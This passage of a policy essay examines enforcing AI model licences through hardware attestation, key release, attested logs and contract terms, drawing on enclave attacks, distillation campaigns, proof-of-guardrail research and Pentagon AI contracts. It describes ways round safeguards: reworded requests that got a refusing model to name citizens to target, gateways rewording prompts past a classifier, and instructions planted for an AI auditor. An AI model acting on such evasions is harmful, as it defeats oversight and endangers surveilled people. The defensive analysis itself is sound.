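Published measurements of cost and speed are scarce. NVIDIA's account of the flow includes neither, and OPAQUE's public tests check whether the software makes the right decision, not how quickly. An attestation involves only a few short messages, so hourly renewals for 64 servers, or 1,536 a day, should be a light load. Encrypting data as they move between the CPU and the GPUs probably adds more overhead, because it continues for as long as the model runs.

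Much of the expense may be staff time, because somebody has to approve each firmware update, add replacement chips to the list and keep the key service running day and night.

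## When an attestation can replace a partner's word

Under an ordinary licence, the licensor has to take the partner's word about which software it runs. Attestation-based key release can remove that need by giving the key only to servers that have loaded the approved build.

This claim covers rules about which software runs and on which machine, but not rules about purpose. Even for those rules, a failed attestation doesn't prove a breach. NVIDIA warns that a repair can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel in one of its GPUs. The GPU then works normally, but some older drivers report a mismatch and attestation fails. Attestation also can't make the company run anything. NVIDIA notes that whoever operates the machines can still switch them off or block the network.

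Even for rules about software, the claim rests on six premises:

1. The hardware is genuine and its signing keys are secret.
2. The measurement covers everything that affects the rule.
3. The approved build does what the licence requires.
4. The key and the decrypted weights stay inside the protected environment.
5. The state that the verifier checked still holds later.
6. The key authority applies the policy honestly.

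All six premises have to hold. If each independently had a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all six did would be about 74%. Technical measures can strengthen each premise, and a contractual duty can cover some of the remaining risk.

### Genuine hardware and secret keys

A partner that learned a processor's signing key could report approved measurements while running any software it liked. Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated secure enclave protections on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*.

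The makers regard such attacks as outside their threat models, the sets of attacks they design their products to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's earlier statement to that effect unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. NVIDIA lists physical attack among the things its design does not protect against. But according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD issued firmware updates in December 2025 for a different flaw that required physical access, while maintaining that the flaw was out of scope.

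Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. His objection is especially strong for a model licence. A cloud customer can hope that the cloud company keeps intruders away from the machines, but here the telecoms company that controls the machines is also the party they must be protected from.

Meta has a similar problem with Private Processing, a system that lets WhatsApp users have AI summarise their messages without Meta seeing them. Meta runs the servers, and it is also the party users need protection from. After an outside audit, it restricted which CPUs the system would trust. The list of 64 CPUs in the telecoms policy works the same way, making a signing key stolen from any other processor useless. But the telecoms company has all 64 approved processors in its own building, and the list doesn't protect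 against a key extracted from one of those.

The contract therefore needs a duty of physical custody. The company could keep the servers in locked cages with numbered seals and cameras, record who opens them, give notice of repairs and let the licensor inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, and need not be completely tamper-proof. The paper is about regulation and treaties, but its standard suits a licence too. A seal would not stop an extraction, but a broken one would give the licensor grounds to revoke the server's approval and investigate.

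These duties are weaker against a government. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) warns that nation-state attackers may be able to forge attestations that ordinary attackers could not. A defence ministry may also refuse inspections.

### What the measurement leaves out

Trail of Bits audited Private Processing before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the system loaded configuration files after taking the measurement. A malicious insider could have used them to add code, and the attestation would still have passed. In another, the measurement omitted tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system, and false tables could have exposed protected memory.

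Meta now restricts what the configuration files can contain and checks the tables during start-up. It fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partially before launch, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. Trail of Bits thinks other systems are likely to repeat these mistakes. As a general rule, it says a protected environment should either measure anything it loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

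Some things that affect the licence are outside the protected environment. In NVIDIA's division of responsibilities, the customer's side controls the gateway that receives prompts and passes them to the model. If the telecoms company set its gateway to reword a ministry's prompts to get them past the safety classifier, every measurement would stay the same.

The licence can forbid the company from altering prompts in this way or supplying settings the parties have not agreed on. It can also require the company to report any gap it finds in the measurement. But the licensor writes the image, so most such gaps will be the licensor's own mistakes. It should therefore commission a security review before it releases any keys.

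### Known code and good behaviour

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that someone who has only the hash of a closed program must trust its supplier for everything else. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a measurement indicates good code only if it can be traced to source code that someone has audited and built reproducibly.

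The telecoms licensor writes the build itself, so it has little reason to fear a hidden back door, but a bug might still let the company read the weights or bypass the classifier on a server that passes every check. NVIDIA's list of exclusions includes vulnerable code in the program that runs the model. The list also includes applications that log their users' data, which is a concern for the company.

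Small programs are easier to check. Xie and colleagues built a relay for AI traffic whose trusted path is only 851 lines long. When they planted ten faults, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The telecoms image is far bigger, so reviewers would probably miss a larger share of its faults.

If the licensor won't show its source code to the company, Imamura's design offers a partial substitute for reading it. One protected environment compiles the code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the compiled program. A second environment runs automated tests on the same source and signs the results. The company checks that both statements contain the same source hash and that the measurement matches the running server. It then knows that the program came from code that produced those test results.

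Imamura's prototype ran one security scanner on Python code, a far simpler task than auditing a model server. A developer could also run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that the party relying on the results specify which audits it requires. The licence could list those audits and provide for an agreed expert to review the source.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

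*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem close to rule 1. A stranger runs an AI agent (a model that can operate tools such as web search) for a user. The stranger claims that a guardrail, a program much like a safety classifier, screens every answer, but the user cannot check this.

In their system, the agent's developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts it in a protected environment on AWS. The environment measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent and passes its traffic through the guardrail. On request, the environment signs a statement containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the answer. The wrapper and guardrail are open source, so the user can compute the correct measurement and compare it with the one in the statement.

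The check caught every simulated attack: 10 out of 10 altered guardrails, 100 out of 100 altered attestations and 100 out of 100 altered answers. The protected environment made the guardrails and the agent between 25% and 38% slower, with a reported average of 34%. Producing an attestation took about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took about five.

The protected machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one at $0.0104, mainly because it needed more memory. Both machines were cheap, so the ratio is a poor guide to the extra cost of protecting an expensive GPU server. Overheads also depend on the design. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, attested a policy check on each action an AI agent took, using an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and measured an overhead below 1%.

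A valid proof does not show that an answer is safe. One guardrail in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, detected only 54% of the unsafe content in its test, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. Answers to the unsafe prompts it missed could still carry valid attestations. A malicious developer can also study an open-source guardrail to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. *KNOX* has the same limitation, because it uses a language model to judge whether actions comply with regulations, and that model can be wrong.

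In the experiment, the wrapper called Llama Guard through an outside company's service, so the user also had to trust that service. The telecoms company's classifier would run inside the attested image, which would remove the need to trust an outside service but wouldn't make the classifier more accurate. The licence could require the company to report classifier failures it notices and install improved versions by a deadline.

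### Keeping the weights inside

Once decrypted, the weights could leak through a side channel, an indirect trace such as timing or power use that reveals secret data. NVIDIA excludes side channels from its protections. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* treats a newly reported group of side channels as out of scope and advises software developers to write programs whose timing and memory access don't depend on secrets. The build's author must therefore do much of the work of preventing these leaks.

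The weights are also readable in the GPU's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the GPU controls which code may read this memory but does not encrypt its contents, because encryption would slow every computation step too much.

When a model is spread across several H100 GPUs, the connections between them are unencrypted, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025). To protect the data, Meta relies partly on the connections' high speed and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt these connections, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A licensor whose model needs several GPUs could require the newer hardware.

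The contract can forbid attempts to extract the weights and require the company to report a suspected leak soon enough that an injunction might still help, for example within 24 hours. It should also require the company to delete its encrypted files when the licence ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep encrypted weights until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

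### After the key is released

A launch measurement describes a server as it started. If an intruder altered the program in memory after launch, the server could still send the same launch measurement, and the key service would renew the server's lease.

Linux can record a hash of each file a machine uses while running, and a verifier can compare this record with an approved list. The comparison would reveal an unapproved program loaded from disk, but not necessarily a change made only in memory. Researchers have long argued that attestation should also cover how software behaves while it runs. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an AI agent's observed actions stay within its authorised job.

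Regular restarts are simpler. Meta reboots all of Private Processing's virtual machines regularly and releases a new base image every week, and approval for an old image expires within weeks. Meta also publishes a list of revoked components every three hours. The signature on each list expires after 24 hours, so a server can't keep presenting an old list.

A server can also become unsafe without changing, when someone discovers a flaw in it. AMD (2026) disclosed flaws in its server processors that February, after internal and outside audits, and referred operators to their server makers for updates. If a server maker took three weeks to supply an update and the telecoms company took another two to install it, the servers would have a publicly known flaw for five weeks.

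A patching deadline covers this risk, and the release policy can enforce the deadline. If the company has 14 days to install an update, the licensor can remove the old firmware from the approved list on day 15. But the verifier needs reliable evidence of the firmware version. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system accepted whatever version the firmware reported, so compromised firmware could have reported a false one. Meta now checks the version against a certificate signed by AMD.

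If no update exists, Meta would consider switching off Private Processing. A licence should settle whether the licensor may suspend a partner that has done nothing wrong, and who bears the cost.

### The key authority

Because anyone who can edit the release policy can get the key, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against letting too many people change it.

A public record makes misconduct easier to detect. Meta submits a hash of each security-critical component to a log run by Cloudflare, a separate company. Entries can be added to the log, but old ones cannot be altered. WhatsApp will not connect to a server running components that are not in the log. Meta could still approve a harmful build, but the log would contain a record of it. The telecoms licensor could log every policy change in a similar way and require two people to approve each one.

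The key authority could also make a binding promise to follow the written policy, keep complete logs and submit to audits. AWS has made a comparable promise about its Nitro servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how AWS designed these servers so that its own staff cannot access customers' data on them. An outside company examined the design at AWS's request, and AWS put the guarantee in its service terms, which should give customers a contractual claim if the design fails.

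### Applying the premises to rules 1 and 2

A company can comply fully with rule 1 by running the approved build, even if the build's classifier misses half of all forbidden prompts. A licensor that wants better results must improve the classifier or rely on its other rules. Rule 2 limits the model to 64 named servers.

| What goes wrong | Effect on rule 1 | Effect on rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An approved server's signing keys leak | Altered software can pass as the approved build | Another machine can pass as a named server |
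| The measurement misses something | The company can change how the build behaves | None, unless the weights leak |
| The build has a flaw | The company may be able to bypass the classifier | None, unless the weights leak |
| The weights leak | Other software can run the model | Other machines can run the model |
| Someone alters the server after the check | Altered software may run until a restart | None, unless the weights leak |
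| The key authority is dishonest | It can approve another build | It can approve another server |

Rule 2 therefore depends directly on only three of the six premises. The company should still promise in writing to obey both rules, because any of these failures could happen without the licensor noticing. If the licensor later discovers one, the promise gives it a claim against the company.

### Who the licensor trusts instead

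With attestation, the licensor trusts the chip maker, the build's author and the key authority instead of the partner. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) similarly argues that the need for trust remains but shifts to the hardware vendor's certificates and the verifier's independence.

The chip maker is probably the hardest of the three to check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) says the GPU protections are complex and proprietary, and that outside researchers have few detailed specifications to study. Meta's threat model excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers.

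This is still usually a good exchange for the licensor. The telecoms company might gain millions from a forbidden contract, while the chip maker would gain nothing from it and would risk its whole business by forging attestations. But a chip maker's mistake can expose every partner that uses the same processors, whereas a dishonest partner endangers only its own licence.

The licensor often writes the build and controls the key itself, in which case it is trusting its own engineers. The telecoms company has to trust the licensor's software with its customers' data and trust the key authority to keep its service running.

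## Rules about purpose, people and outputs

Suppose the hardware is genuine, the build is sound and the key authority is honest. A hospital that buys access from the telecoms company asks the model to translate a voicemail in which a man says he will arrive on Thursday with his brother. An intelligence unit intercepts the same message and asks for the same translation. The servers run the same build, receive the same text and return the same answer, but the second request breaks rule 4 because it is part of a mass surveillance programme.

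Real surveillance includes a lot of routine document work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members, and that used Claude to translate, summarise, draft and format documents. Anthropic links the operation to the Chinese state.

Some rules depend on what people do with an answer. For example, two benefits offices might each ask the model to summarise an application, and each time it recommends refusal. A caseworker at the first office reads the file and can overrule the recommendation, while a program at the second sends the refusal letter automatically. The telecoms licence has no rule about this, but Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" such a recommendation before anyone acts on it, so the second office would be in breach. The policy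 does not require this review for decisions wholly in the applicant's favour, such as granting a benefit.

Rule 5 has the same problem. Two software firms each collect 50,000 answers to programming questions. One puts them in a help system for its customers, and the other trains a rival model on them.

In each pair, the difference lies outside the machine, and an attestation covers only the machine's state. Let *s* be everything that a program in the protected environment can observe, including the software, settings, prompts, outputs and any credentials sent with them. An automatic check is a function *f* that turns *s* into a verdict. If a permitted use and a forbidden use produce the same *s*, they get the same verdict *f*(*s*), so the check must either allow the breach or block the legitimate customer. Stronger hardware makes *s* more trustworthy but doesn't add the information needed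 to tell the two uses apart. If ten of 1,000 identical requests serve surveillance, blocking them all stops ten breaches but also blocks 990 permitted requests.

There are two ways to add to *s*. The program can wait for more traffic, since 40,000 translated calls among the same 300 people are hard to explain as hospital work. Or an outside party can sign a statement, for example that the customer is a hospital. The program can check the signature but not whether the statement is true, so the licensor again has to trust the signer.

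### Barred customers

For rule 3, the licensor could issue a signed credential to each customer, and the approved build could refuse any request that lacks one. The telecoms company could then no longer add a customer without the licensor knowing, and the licensor could cut off a barred customer by letting its credential expire.

This check does not show who is using the credential. In September Anthropic described one Claude account that was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, a criminal used a stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic also found that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, resold American models through a shell company with no obvious link to it. All three would have passed a credential check until somebody investigated.

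The licence should therefore require the telecoms company to find out who owns and controls each customer, repeat the check every year and keep the documents. It should also ban customers from reselling access or sharing credentials without approval. When Anthropic suspects resale on its own service, it can make the user verify their identity and ban them if they don't. The licensor has no direct relationship with the telecoms company's customers, so it would need a clause obliging the company to run these identity checks on request and ban customers who don't comply.

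### Surveillance and human review

A safety classifier can catch users who reveal their purpose, and the model may refuse them. Anthropic's cases show that both can be unreliable. Claude refused to write a weekly "stability maintenance" report for a user linked to Chinese security services, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target. Claude also refused explicit profiling requests from two Iranian units, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for help with surveillance software. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often its safeguards fail.

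Sometimes no single conversation contains a clue to misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Anthropic argues in the same report, when discussing biology, that a classifier can't both permit beneficial research and prevent harm when the user's intent is unclear. It also wants information about the account and its institution, and stored data. The argument seems to apply equally to translation.

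A classifier that compares all of a customer's sessions would do better, and might notice the 300 people whose calls keep appearing. But the customer could replace names with codes before sending the text, or split the work between several accounts.

The contract can require the company to obtain the missing facts before each government project starts, through a signed statement of the project's purpose and data sources, with copies of any court orders or consents. A false statement would itself be a breach, and would be much easier to prove than mass surveillance. The company should also have to report suspected surveillance within, say, 72 hours of learning about it, without waiting for proof.

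For human review, the licence could require a record of who reviewed each recommendation, how long they took and what they changed. Software can require somebody to click "approve" but can't verify that they read the file. If the caseworkers approved 5,000 refusals in a row at four seconds each, the licensor would have good reason to ask questions, though a slower pace would not prove that they had thought about the cases.

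Control of the key becomes useful once the licensor learns of a breach. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build an interception platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the finished platform ran on the service's own premises with a locally installed model, so the ban did not stop it. If that model had needed a key lease, its licensor could have refused the next renewal, but it would not have learned from the lease what the platform was for.

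### What the distillation campaigns revealed

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

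Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which is unremarkable for a business customer. The prompts could also look harmless, a typical one being a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

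Anthropic could see this because it ran the service. The telecoms licensor would have much less to go on.

| Evidence | Developer's own service | Telecoms company's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive prompts | The developer can compare all its customers | Software in the approved build can compare this company's customers |
| Internet addresses and other request data | The developer's servers record them | The company's gateway records them and could alter them |
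| Payment methods shared between accounts | In the developer's billing records | In the company's billing records |
| Timing coordinated between accounts | Visible across the whole service | Visible only within this company's traffic |
| The same group's activity elsewhere | Other companies may share what they find | The licensor would have to match outside reports to the company's records |

The licensor could build a detector for repetitive prompts into the approved image, but identifying who was responsible for them would be harder. Anthropic used request data to trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

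These are Anthropic's findings about its competitors, and it uses them to argue for export controls. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses the same three developers and three others, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American companies. They say the accused companies spread their campaigns across several providers so that no single provider would notice. They recommend comparing activity across developers, cloud companies and resellers. Activity on a partner's sealed servers would be missing from that comparison unless the licence required the partner to contribute data.

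### Limits on collecting outputs

A rate limit in the approved build would stop the largest campaigns. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, about 15 times the telecoms company's sessions in a year. A campaign the size of DeepSeek's would be harder to stop, because one customer limited to 500 exchanges a day could still collect 182,500 in a year. A busy ministry might find that same limit too low for its ordinary work.

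The limit also needs a counter that the company can't turn back. Das (2026) warns in the Internet-Draft *Beyond Attestation* that someone could restore an older copy of a virtual machine, and with it an older count. A customer that had used 100 answers would then appear to have used only 20. Keeping the count on the licensor's server, or in protected hardware that software can't reset, prevents this.

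The approved build can also withhold the outputs that are most useful for copying a model, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. For the same reason, Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. But Das accepts that anyone who may lawfully collect ordinary answers can still train a model on them. The server's settings cannot control where answers go after they leave it.

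The remaining protection is contractual. The licence could ban the company and its customers from passing on outputs in bulk, with an exception for answers that reach users through an ordinary product. The ban should also cover conversation logs because, according to Anthropic, another Chinese developer, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. The transcripts came from intermediaries that had logged their users' conversations. The company should also keep a list of the data used to train each of its models and let an auditor compare the list with the files.

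### Logs written by attested code

If the approved build writes the log itself and records each session before releasing an answer, the company can't leave sessions out without changing the build and failing attestation.

The log also has to survive after the build has written it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a common method, the hash chain, in which each record contains a cryptographic reference to the one before. If *r*ᵢ is the record of session *i* and H is a hash function, the program calculates

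*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two together. Changing session 500 changes *h*₅₀₀ and every later value. The protected environment signs the latest value with a key the company can't read, so the company can't create a false chain. It could still delete the newest records and present an older signed value as the latest. To prevent that, each server can send its latest value and session count to the licensor whenever it renews its lease. With hourly renewals, the company could hide at most about an hour of traffic on each server.

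The licensor does not need to receive the conversations. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected environment hashes the inputs and outputs of each computation and signs the result. Anyone who later obtains the text can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. The telecoms company could therefore keep the text while the licensor held only the hashes. If an auditor chose session 48,213, the company would have to produce text that matched its hash. (The program should add a random value to each record before hashing it, or someone could guess a short prompt and test the guess.)

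A hash can't restore deleted text, so the company's duty to keep records still matters, and the licence should treat missing text as a breach.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies similar methods to a public agency that uses AI to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep its model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write proposals to suit them, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the approved version. For each proposal, the protected environment signs a bundle containing:

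- a hash of the original file
- a hash of the cleaned-up text given to the model
- the measurement of the model and scoring rules
- the time
- the model's scores and reasons.

The bundle goes into a log where any later deletion or change can be detected. A human panel then makes the funding decision and records it separately, along with any disagreement with the model. A benefits office could keep the same two records, and an auditor could compare them to see how often its caseworkers did not follow the model's advice.

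The paper tests the design only by reasoning through six threats, including altered scores, a substituted model and hidden instructions in a proposal, and reports no prototype or measurements. The design's weakest point for a model licence is that text is cleaned before it enters the protected environment, so an auditor has to trust the record of the original file. The telecoms company's gateway has the same problem, because it handles prompts before the build records them.

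The paper also states that attestation can't prove a score is fair or scientifically correct. Likewise, a complete log would show that the intelligence unit asked for a translation, but not how the unit obtained the voicemail.

### Audits that reveal only the result

An auditor can sometimes check private material without seeing it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a system for testing a model when its developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions. Both sides check the attestation of a protected environment before sending it their encrypted files. The environment runs the test and publishes one overall result, signed together with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. A user can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

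The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, compressed to fit in a protected environment on AWS. It answered 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering knowledge, summarising and toxic content. On the knowledge test it scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. The two gave toxic answers at similar rates, 2.4% and 2.6%.

The prototype was slow and expensive, mainly because it ran on a CPU. It produced fewer than two tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on a similar CPU without protection and $0.12 on the GPU. The protected version therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, which matches the ratio for the unprotected CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected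 GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

The telecoms licensor could use such an audit to show the company that a new build blocks enough forbidden prompts, without revealing the prompts. But the audit tests the model, not the people using it, so it gives no evidence about rules 3, 4 or 5.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) comes closer to auditing use. An AI auditor in a protected environment searches one party's private files and answers another party's questions with true, false, unsure or error. Each reply carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. In the telecoms example, the private files would be the conversation log, and the licensor might ask whether any customer had tracked named people's movements for more than a week.

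Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. It mostly confirmed that the code implemented the paper, and the few unexpected answers appeared correct on inspection. When the paper was swapped for a wrong one chosen at random, the system rejected every match. However, the swap also changed 18 answers to more subjective questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, even though the code was the same. Whether a use counts as mass surveillance is at least as subjective. Rowstron also only simulated the protected hardware, and sent the material to Google's Gemini for analysis, which a defence ministry would be unlikely to accept.

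The audited party could cheat by planting instructions to the AI auditor in its files. Rowstron's system can't rule this out, but it keeps a signed record of every file the auditor read, so the trick leaves evidence for a later contract or legal claim. The party could also leave out incriminating files before the audit starts. An attested log would help, because the auditor could check that it had received every session.

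### Privacy of the partner's customers

Customers who chose a partner-hosted model for its privacy could fairly object that logging every conversation to enforce a ban on mass surveillance is itself mass surveillance. The log would also attract thieves and governments with court orders. Using an AI auditor removes a practical protection, because it can read all 10 million conversations, while human auditors can read only a few thousand.

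Anthropic's September report partly supports the objection. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. As a result, Anthropic saw security-camera data about one targeted person, sent by a user probably connected to the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic had good reasons to investigate, but it described both cases publicly, and a foreign ministry reading the report might well decide to prevent any developer from accessing its prompts.

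Hashes and daily totals address much of the objection, because they let a licensor confirm that a log is complete without reading it. But a sudden rise in an intelligence agency's daily totals might still reveal an operation.

Restricted questions protect most of the data but not every secret. Two bits can reveal whether a ministry has asked about a particular journalist. In principle, 33 yes-or-no answers can single out one person among eight billion, so an 80-bit limit leaves plenty of room for abuse. The licence should limit the subjects of the questions as well as their number, and let the company refuse questions outside rules 3 to 5.

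Automatic review of every conversation would also expose many innocent people. Suppose 200 of the 10 million sessions involve surveillance, and an AI auditor recognises half of them but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sessions. It would flag about 100,100 sessions, of which 100 would be real breaches. Someone would have to read roughly 1,000 innocent conversations for each breach found.

That favours starting with records that contain no conversations, as Smith says Microsoft did with the Israeli military. A licensor could use session totals and customer records to choose whom to investigate, and allow an independent auditor to read conversations only when there is a specific suspicion about one customer. The licensor should tell customers about this before they sign. Some will refuse, and the licensor then has to decide whether to supply a customer whose use it can't check.

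## Three US defence agreements compared

Defence ministries are among the hardest customers to check, and the US military is powerful enough to punish a supplier whose limits it dislikes. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Pentagon then sought new terms for running the models on its classified networks, and three of the four suppliers ended up in different positions.

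| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions | Reportedly no veto over lawful operations |
| Who runs the safeguards | Nobody at Anthropic after delivery, though the model keeps its training | OpenAI | Reportedly Google, which adjusts its filters on request |
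| What the supplier can see | Nothing after delivery | Enough to check its limits, according to OpenAI | Not public |
| Power to stop use | None over a delivered model | Can terminate the contract | Not public |
| What happened | The Pentagon excluded it, and it sued | Signed on 27 February 2026 | Signed |

### Written limits

Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for military customers before the dispute. The policy let them analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and do some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The surveillance ban was narrower than rule 4 of the invented telecoms licence, which protects people of every nationality.

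In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive objected that the law permits too much surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. An agency that did this to millions of people might break Anthropic's ban while complying with a clause that allows all lawful uses. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He accepts that they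 may one day be critical to national defence, but thinks current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human.

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and added clauses. Extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bar the Pentagon from letting the model independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. They also rule out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced further wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through the use of commercially bought personal data, which covers Amodei's example. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The next day Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the new wording but not formally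 signed it.

The added wording depends on intention. If an analyst searches phone records to find a foreign agent and gathers data on 50,000 Americans along the way, the Pentagon could argue that it did not deliberately monitor them.

OpenAI says its limits would survive a change in the law because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published extracts only partly support this. They cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but they also permit all lawful purposes "consistent with applicable law". A court could read that phrase as meaning the law in force when the Pentagon uses the model.

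Only press reports describe Google's terms for classified work. Google reportedly has no veto over lawful operations. Hegseth's January order suggests Google's contract also allows any lawful use, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the papers.

### Who runs the safeguards

The commercial version of Claude has software that detects harmful requests as they arrive and sometimes intervenes. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

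Anthropic still influences Claude Gov through training, which may lead the model to refuse some requests. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before the Pentagon approves it. An approved version doesn't change, and Anthropic has to train a complete replacement to alter the model's behaviour.

OpenAI keeps its model in a cloud service and runs the safeguards around it, including classifiers that the company can update. It says it will not supply models without safety training or install them on edge devices, which are computers near where the work happens, such as on board a drone. Engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. A contract document dated 27 February allows the engineers to work at combatant commands, according to The Intercept. The government blacked out all of the document's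 "System Oversight" section.

Another document raises doubts about how strict the model itself would be. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract, numbered P00003, that the news site obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. OpenAI's deliverables in that version include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of P00003 that day.

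OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. It says the document appears to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that the document was not final. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI", which leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it.

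The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but only weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to it. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, and its text would probably show what OpenAI accepted, but the government redacted that too. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses in its reports.

Even if OpenAI did supply a model that rarely refuses, its classifiers outside the model could still block requests. But there would be less protection if a classifier missed something.

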